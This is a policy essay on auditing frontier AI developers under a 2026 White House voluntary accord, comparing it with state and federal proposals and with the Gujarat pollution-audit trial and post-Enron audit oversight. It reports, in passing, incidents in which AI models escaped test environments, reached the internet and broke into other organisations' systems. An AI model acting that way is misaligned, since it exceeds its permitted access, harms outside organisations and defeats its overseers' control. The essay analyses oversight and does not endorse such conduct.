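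That last phrase follows several incidents. Mascellino reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their intended environments. The accord's examples don't include bias, privacy or misleading customers, so an audit under the accord, like one in Illinois, could leave most AI ethics clauses unchecked.

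The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems. The third is an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses the same controls. The fourth is an independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the staff who run the controls, the internal team and the external auditor. The committee must also make sure that the company deals with their findings.

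Both the internal team and the outside auditor have to judge whether controls are "operating as intended". This test is weak when the company sets the target. A filter designed to block 80% of requests for help with hacking is operating as intended if it blocks 80%, and the auditor could accurately report this without anyone having asked whether 80% is enough. EY had the same difficulty when it audited Facebook against Facebook's own definition of "frequently".

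The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also gives companies a wide choice. One company could hire an accounting firm to examine its records, and another could hire a research group to test its models. Both companies would meet the third layer, but the accounting firm might never see a model misbehave, and the research group might never learn who approved a model's release.

None of the four layers requires a company to publish any of the auditor's findings. These go to the board committee, so customers and the government may learn only that an audit took place.

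### The December dates

The accord originally had no timetable. In October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 3 December, its members met the six companies and agreed on dates, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

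| Date | Commitment | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Second |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Third |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | First |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | Fourth |
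| No date | Finish an audit | Third |

The commitment on the board meeting is weaker than the others. The companies "will aim" to hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

The deadlines allow a company to hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably use as criteria. The auditor could spend that month advising on the standards, but it would then be judging the company against rules it had helped to write. It is also unclear whether all six companies will adopt the same minimum. Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, but the December statement refers to "internal" standards, which could differ between companies.

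The board committees will probably meet before any auditor has much to report. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 31 days before the meeting's target date. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even an AAL-1 audit, their lowest level, takes from a few weeks to a few months. A committee that meets on time is therefore likely to rely mainly on what the company's own staff say. Because there is no deadline for finishing the audit, a company could sign a contract in December, receive the report in 2028, and still meet every deadline.

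### Which auditors the companies have chosen

The White House statement names no auditors. Anthropic has the most obvious candidates, because it had already started to appoint outside evaluators. *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations* (Chen, 2026) reported Anthropic's choice of Accenture on 19 September, ten days before the accord. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio.

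Whether any of these firms would count as Anthropic's auditor depends on which text applies. An evaluator is enough under the accord, but the December statement mentions only an "external auditor". Accenture is a large consulting company, so any other business it does with Anthropic would also be relevant, but the accord doesn't require either company to disclose it.

METR already knows Anthropic's models and staff, so an existing arrangement like this could be better than one made in a hurry. But if all six companies relabel work they had already commissioned, the deadline will have added very little.

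### How internal audit could work at a frontier developer

The second layer could be a proper internal audit function or much less. A team that also repairs the controls would be checking its own work, which internal auditors are supposed to avoid. The accord's wording allows for a team that only follows up on whether engineers have made the repairs, which would avoid this problem. The December wording is less promising, because a team that will "monitor model safety" sounds like part of the controls. A company might meet that commitment by renaming its existing safety staff.

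*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes a more independent design. A chief audit executive identifies the company's largest risks and proposes what to review over the coming months. The board approves the plan, and the auditors report directly to the board.

The auditors can examine the model, the technical systems around it, or the way the company makes decisions. The table applies these three options to a developer that wants to keep models from reaching the internet during testing. The example questions are invented, and the ratings come from the paper.

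| Level | Example question | How fast findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model try to leave its test environment? | Fast | High | High |
| System | Would the network block it, and would the logs record the attempt? | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Who can allow internet access, and who hears about an escape? | Slowly | Low | Low |

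Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and may delay a release. Their findings lose value as people discover new ways around a model's safeguards, and the audits don't protect against theft of the weights. Audits at the other two levels cover more of the company, and their findings stay useful longer because access controls and committees change less often than models.

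The incidents behind the accord are a good argument for auditing the systems models run in. Anthropic's models reached the internet from test environments and then got into outside systems. An auditor who had tested those environments' connections might have found the internet access before any model used it, without predicting how the model would behave.

A fully outsourced audit team is more independent than an in-house one, whose members depend on the company for their careers, but it takes sensitive information to another firm. Gomez and colleagues favour a mix, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and decides how much each of them may see. This seems sensible for a field with so few experts. However, if those specialists came from the firm that also does the third-layer audit, that firm would be reviewing its own staff's work.

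A yearly cycle would be too slow for models. The paper cites an estimate that developers put out a major release about every 110 days, which means more than three releases between yearly audits. Other options are half-yearly or quarterly audits, quick reviews after particular events, and continuous auditing by software, and the company can combine these. A yearly review might be enough for the board's procedures, while a new model's safeguards would need checking before each release.

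The last choice is what the auditors may see. Gomez and colleagues divide the information into four kinds:

- structural, such as organisation charts and safety policies
- procedural, such as internal reports and the design of controls
- operational, such as interviews with staff and incident records
- technical, such as test results, logs and code

An auditor with only the first two kinds could confirm that the company has a rule against connecting test environments to the internet. To find out whether anyone broke it, the auditor would need the logs and probably a conversation with the engineers. More access makes the audit better but also creates more opportunities for theft and careless leaks. The paper discusses several precautions, including tiered access, a controlled "clean room" for reading sensitive material, and limits on how long an auditor can use a system and how much data they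 can take from it.

Rugaber and colleagues point out that some of the accord's measures resemble what the companies were already doing or had promised. Proper internal audit would go further. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with their own safety frameworks.

Having auditors report directly to the board could matter a great deal. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord's fourth layer, directors should hear from people other than those executives. This would work only if the auditors knew about the warnings and the directors were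 willing to overrule management.

### Who counts as qualified and independent

The most detailed criticism of the third layer comes from a company that sells such assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an independent assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise, and announce that they had hired external auditors, with audits of very different quality. One might pay for a three-week review of policies about biological weapons, while the other gives a team six months and full access to its models.

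Desai also worries that when an auditor finds a serious security flaw, the developer might dispute it or press the auditor to narrow the audit's scope to exclude it. Nothing in the four layers stops a company from replacing an auditor who refuses. Even under the EU's Digital Services Act, which has much more detailed rules on independence, X was able to replace FTI after one critical report.

She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work starts, defined criteria and independent checks on audit quality. Reports should also state what the auditor left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

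Schellman would gain from such rules because it provides accredited AI assurance. Desai cites the combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 certification as an example of progress but does not mention in that passage that Schellman was the first accredited auditor for AIUC-1. Strict accreditation could favour established firms like hers over research groups such as METR, whose strength is knowing how models fail. Desai partly allows for this by saying that the work needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and by recommending accreditation only "where appropriate".

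Anyone can check the main criticism against the accord's wording, so her interest in the outcome doesn't weaken it. The six companies could answer much of the criticism without waiting for the government by publishing their auditors' names, the scope of the work, and any other payments they make to those firms.

### The case for voluntary action

The administration's main argument is that rules would slow a technology in which the United States is ahead. Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, which he expects to be bigger than the industrial revolution, and said the race with China would have a winner and a loser. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president also said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. This is a reasonable argument against rules that would delay releases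 for months, but it is less persuasive against defining what makes an auditor independent, which would take the companies very little time.

The signatories put more emphasis on trust. Huang said that trust and innovation don't conflict and that companies earn trust through safety. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But an audit report that only directors read can't do much to build public confidence. If trust is the aim, the companies have a good reason to publish at least a summary, as Illinois will require.

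Speed is probably the best argument for a voluntary deal. The companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing the accord, while the Illinois law gave developers almost 18 months before its audit requirement begins. A voluntary deal also lets auditors and companies try different methods before legislators fix one in law. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

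Some evidence suggests that the companies will restrain themselves without a law. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the signing, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing progress sometimes meant not training a model. Yet OpenAI's executives had reportedly dismissed earlier warnings. Both reports could be accurate, so a company's record of restraint can't replace an outside check.

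Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing, citing the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, went further and called for legal liability, regulation and changes to the competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. A voluntary audit is weakest against that pressure. If acting on an auditor's finding would delay a model by two months while rivals released theirs, the company would be at a disadvantage, and the accord has no penalty for ignoring the finding.

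The signatories disagree about how much the accord settles. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei and Zuckerberg called it a start, and Amodei said the way to address the risks was "still under discussion". According to the text, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law.

### A federal draft with licensed verifiers

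Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already drafted a law that would answer part of Desai's criticism. Their discussion draft of 2 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), provides for licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs) to examine frontier developers. California's new scheme also calls its auditors IVOs but makes them optional.

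The draft splits the IVO's work into an audit and an assessment. In the audit, the IVO checks whether the developer complied with the sections on transparency and verification. In the assessment, it judges whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and response to detected risks are adequate. An Illinois auditor has to decide only whether a developer substantially complied with its duties, many of which the developer defines in its own framework. Under the federal draft, the IVO could find a framework too weak even if the developer had followed it perfectly.

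"Adequate" is defined, but the definition is hard to apply. The developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $2 billion in benefits, and the only catastrophe it might cause would do $100 billion in damage. If the IVO only compared expected values, the model would pass as long as the chance of catastrophe was below 2%. An IVO that estimated the chance at 1% would approve the model and one that estimated it at 3% would not, but nobody can yet measure such risks that precisely. The test also becomes more lenient as a model's expected benefits grow. If the same model were expected to bring $50 billion in benefits, it could pass with a 49% chance of catastrophe. To rule that out, an IVO would need a separate limit on the risk.

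Like the Illinois law, the draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it defines catastrophic risk in a similar way. However, it counts a company as a frontier developer once it and its affiliates have combined annual revenue above $50 million, a tenth of the Illinois threshold for an audit. The IVOs' work could therefore extend to developers that Illinois exempts from audits.

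The draft would also establish by law a Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Department of Commerce, which would analyse the IVOs' reports to develop guidelines and best practices. If several IVOs found the same weakness at different developers, the center could warn other developers. The accord has no such step, so the other five companies might not learn of a weakness found by one company's auditor unless the companies choose to discuss it.

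The June text was a discussion draft, an early version on which sponsors seek comments, and had no bill number. Almost four months later, the accord still treated federal legislation as only a possibility, so the draft places no duty on any developer for now. If Congress passed it, the effect on Illinois could be large, because one section is headed "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". Depending on how broadly that section applied, a federal audit by a licensed IVO might replace the yearly state audit by a firm the developer chose.

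## Who chooses and pays the auditor: the Gujarat pollution trial

Developers choose and pay their own auditors under the Illinois law, and the White House accord leaves them free to do the same. In a two-year trial with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, economists tested what happens when an outside body chooses and pays the auditors instead (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The auditors measured smoke and waste water from factories, but they had the same conflict of interest as an AI auditor who wants to keep a client.

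### The ordinary system

Gujarat has required audits of many of its more polluting factories since 1996, when the state's High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory in the category studied in the trial hires a private audit firm. The firm visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the regulator.

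The system had safeguards that the White House accord lacks. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, and an audit firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and close a factory that filed no report.

Judging by the price of an audit, these rules achieved little. Factories paid about $480 on average, but taking and analysing all the required samples at a textile factory, the most common kind in the trial, would have cost about $800. Many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use, so it hardly reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the regulator didn't follow up on them, but lost.

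### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 factories that qualified for these audits around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the ordinary system and put the other 233, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
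3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat ones. The most accurate half of auditors earned about $1,050 an audit, and the least accurate quarter about $700.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some factories under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare auditors' figures with independent ones in both groups.

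| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to repeat readings | 56% | 62% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about four-fifths. Under the ordinary system, auditors also seem to have invented figures rather than slightly lowering real ones. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Auditors reported some factories as much dirtier than they were, probably because writing down a safe number was cheaper than measuring.

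The same firms reported differently under the new rules, so better auditors didn't cause the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the whole trial and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules.

Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution. About six months after the last audits, it averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of this difference, and limiting their influence on the average reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

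This makes sense given how the regulator punished factories. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Only the dirtiest factories had much to fear from an honest report, and they were the ones that cleaned up. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a bad audit might respond like the factories just over the limit and change nothing.

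### What the trial can't separate

Every factory under the new rules got randomly assigned auditors, the central fee and the repeat readings together, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. The researchers had too few factories to test them separately.

When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, against a falling trend. The timing suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers didn't randomise it, so something else that changed that year could be responsible. Repeat readings seem to have mattered too. Audit firms whose readings at a factory had recently been repeated became more accurate at factories under the ordinary system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those too.

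Duflo and colleagues also argue that each change needed the others to work. If a central pool pays auditors but the factory still chooses them, they still gain by being lenient. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the factory. This reasoning is convincing, but it comes from economic theory rather than the trial.

The trial was also short. The researchers acknowledge that over ten years, the colleges might have started to collude with the auditors they were checking.

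### When honesty pays

A simple formula shows why the changes might work better together. Suppose an auditor has found a serious problem and can either report it or hide it. An auditor who cared only about money would report it if:

> p × L > q × F

Here *p* is the chance that someone catches a false report, *L* is the auditor's loss if that happens, *q* is the chance that an honest but unfavourable report loses the client, and *F* is the value of the future fees.

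Suppose *p* is 5%, *L* is $2 million, *q* is 50% and *F* is $1 million. Honesty saves the auditor an expected $100,000 (0.05 × $2 million) but costs an expected $500,000 (0.5 × $1 million), so the auditor can expect to be $400,000 better off by hiding the problem.

Random assignment brings *q* close to zero, because the client can't replace the auditor. If *q* fell to 2%, honesty would cost the auditor $20,000 and would be worth it. Without random assignment, checking 20% of reports, as in Gujarat, would not be enough. Even if the checks caught every false report they covered, honesty would save the auditor $400,000 but cost $500,000.

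The formula leaves out the cost of doing the work. Suppose a proper audit costs $150,000 more than an invented one. If the auditor is assigned but not checked more often, honesty would cost the auditor $170,000 and save only $100,000. With both assignment and a 20% check rate, honesty would save $400,000, so the auditor would do the work.

The Gujarat figures fit this account fairly well. The researchers estimated that taking proper measurements cost an auditor about $520 more per factory than taking none, while the new fee was only about $420 above the usual price. So a typical auditor who had been inventing readings would have earned slightly less by starting to measure. Those who started anyway probably feared losing their place in the scheme or their certificate.

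The formula also assumes that false reports are deliberate. Some psychologists think auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they try, and a fine might not reduce that kind of bias. But the same firms reported very differently under the two systems, so incentives clearly could affect their judgement.

### Enron and the inspectorate that followed

Arthur Andersen sold Enron both auditing and consulting, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. The next year, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

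The loss, *L*, was almost the entire firm, so Andersen as a whole should have been willing to give up Enron. But the partners who handled Enron stood to lose their biggest client, while their colleagues elsewhere would bear most of the loss from a scandal. A large penalty for the firm may therefore do little to change the decision of the person who signs the report.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It restricted the other services auditors can sell to clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that inspects, investigates and fines audit firms. Three former SEC chairs also wanted companies to be made to change auditors periodically, but the act didn't include this. The act therefore raised *p* and *L* and reduced *F*, but companies still choose and pay their auditors through a committee of directors.

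The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year and publishes the results. Its main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on KPMG that such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's deficient audits fell from 18 out of 64 to three, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*.

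George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts the latest figure. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% if the earlier trend had continued, and that chance alone would produce so large a drop about one time in 14,000. He suspects that the PCAOB's board, or the SEC above it, removed some of the inspectors' findings. The SEC has replaced almost the whole board since 2025, and the new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer admits that his suspicion is speculation about a confidential process.

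Evidence from other firms and countries is inconclusive. Ho and Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, so inspectors were not lenient with everyone, but this fits either a real improvement at the Big Four or special treatment for them. Worldwide, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose slightly to 35%, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, but other countries' regulators may count different things. The PCAOB also picks audits largely by risk, so a change in how it chose them could have lowered the rate without better audits or interference. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the rate had started to fall before the board changed.

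The PCAOB has been punishing auditors less often. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board PCAOB Enforcement Activity* counted 28 completed cases over audits in 2025 before the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five in the rest of the year. The rate fell from about four a month to one. Penalties for the year fell by half to around $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*, 2026). In June 2026 the PCAOB also proposed dropping its requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

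The PCAOB has survived, however, because the Senate removed a provision to abolish it that the House of Representatives had passed in 2025. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that it now has a plan running to 2030. Its budget, which the SEC must still approve, is about an eighth smaller than in 2025. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors. That body's inspections could raise *p* only while its leaders and funders wanted them to.

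### Would the Gujarat reforms work for AI?

Gujarat had hundreds of factories and dozens of audit firms. But only six companies signed the White House accord, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist evaluators of frontier AI, including those in government, employ only a few hundred people full-time. If three firms were qualified to audit a developer, random assignment would give the developer its preferred firm a third of the time. Random assignment would still be an improvement, because an auditor could no longer count on getting more work by being lenient.

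Random assignment could also send biologists to examine a developer's network security, so the body that assigns auditors would need to draw from a list of firms with the right skills and no conflicts of interest. It should probably assign them for several years, since a new auditor might spend months learning how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in financial auditing for the same reason.

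The biggest difference from Gujarat is that AI auditors depend on access as well as fees. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead a developer to deny them access to future models. Paying auditors from a central pool would not remove that pressure, which METR faces even though it takes no money from AI companies. A law, or a contract covering several models, would also have to prevent the developer from refusing access.

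Auditors' employees have their own incentives. An evaluator who hopes to work at a developer next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if their current employer has none. If the job pays $300,000 a year more, it could matter more to the evaluator than any fee their current employer might lose.

Repeat measurements could work well for some AI audits. A second team could rerun 20% of an auditor's tests on a saved copy of the same model, and a large discrepancy would need an explanation. Checking a judgement is much harder. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether a developer's managers take safety seriously, and no measurement can settle the question. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second opinion, they would learn to write what they expected the second auditor to write.

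### Other ways to choose and pay

The table compares the main alternatives, using the terms of the formula.

| Arrangement | Effect on the auditor's incentive | Main difficulty for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central pool, developer still chooses | Little, because the developer can still drop the auditor | Auditors compete to be lenient |
| Central pool, outside body assigns | *q* falls close to zero | Few qualified auditors |
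| Insurer chooses and pays | The auditor needs to please the insurer | Insurers care mostly about losses they would have to cover |
| Government chooses and pays | The auditor doesn't need the developer's fees | Politicians can cut budgets or replace officials |
| Compulsory rotation | *F* from any one client shrinks | Each new auditor has to learn the company |
| Cooling-off periods | A future job with the client is worth less | Fewer experts are available |
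| Auditor liability | *L* rises | Small auditors can't pay large claims |

Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the auditee, including payment by insurers, pools run by regulators, industry levies and contributions from businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it would reward auditors more for judging risk accurately than for satisfying the client. They don't recommend any payment model yet because there is so little evidence.

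A levy would cost developers little. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $10 million from a developer with $20 billion in revenue, enough for about ten AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. The PCAOB already gets most of its money from an annual fee on public companies and brokers, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*. That fee pays for inspecting auditors, though, and companies still pay for their own audits. CFO Dive reports that the SEC cut the 2026 fee by 18.4%, so a levy can make auditors financially independent of their clients but still leave them dependent on a government agency.

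An insurer that expects to pay for a disaster has good reason to hire a strict auditor, at least for harms that lead to large claims. But it also wants to sell policies, and a developer that dislikes the insurer's auditor could buy cover elsewhere. If business customers were responsible for paying the auditor, each would prefer that the others paid.

Rotating auditors looks weak on its own. Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a factory, but the firms still filed false reports on a large scale. When a firm had to leave one factory, others might hire it for its reputation for leniency. For frontier developers, a five-year limit might be a reasonable backstop, and it would be stricter than the ten years the EU allows for audits of online platforms.

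Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Auditors would be less tempted by the prospect of a job with a client if they had to wait a year before taking it. People who move from a developer to an auditor would only need to stay off audits of their old employer, since banning them from all audits would waste some of the best expertise in a very small field.

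Liability is harder to set at the right level. In the earlier example, with *p* at 5%, the auditor's loss would have to exceed $10 million before honesty became the more profitable choice. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a research group with $3 million could lose no more than that, whatever a court ordered. The threat of lawsuits might drive such groups out of auditing or make them refuse to give clear conclusions. Liability for deliberate or reckless false statements would be a better start, because an auditor could avoid it by being honest.

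There are too few frontier developers for a randomised trial like Gujarat's, but there are enough companies that use AI. New York City could randomly assign auditors to half the employers that publish bias audits of their hiring software, pay those auditors from a common fund, and have a second firm recalculate a fifth of the results in both groups. The trial would show whether auditors report fewer low ratios from similar data when employers choose and pay them. The city would probably need a change in the law or willing employers.
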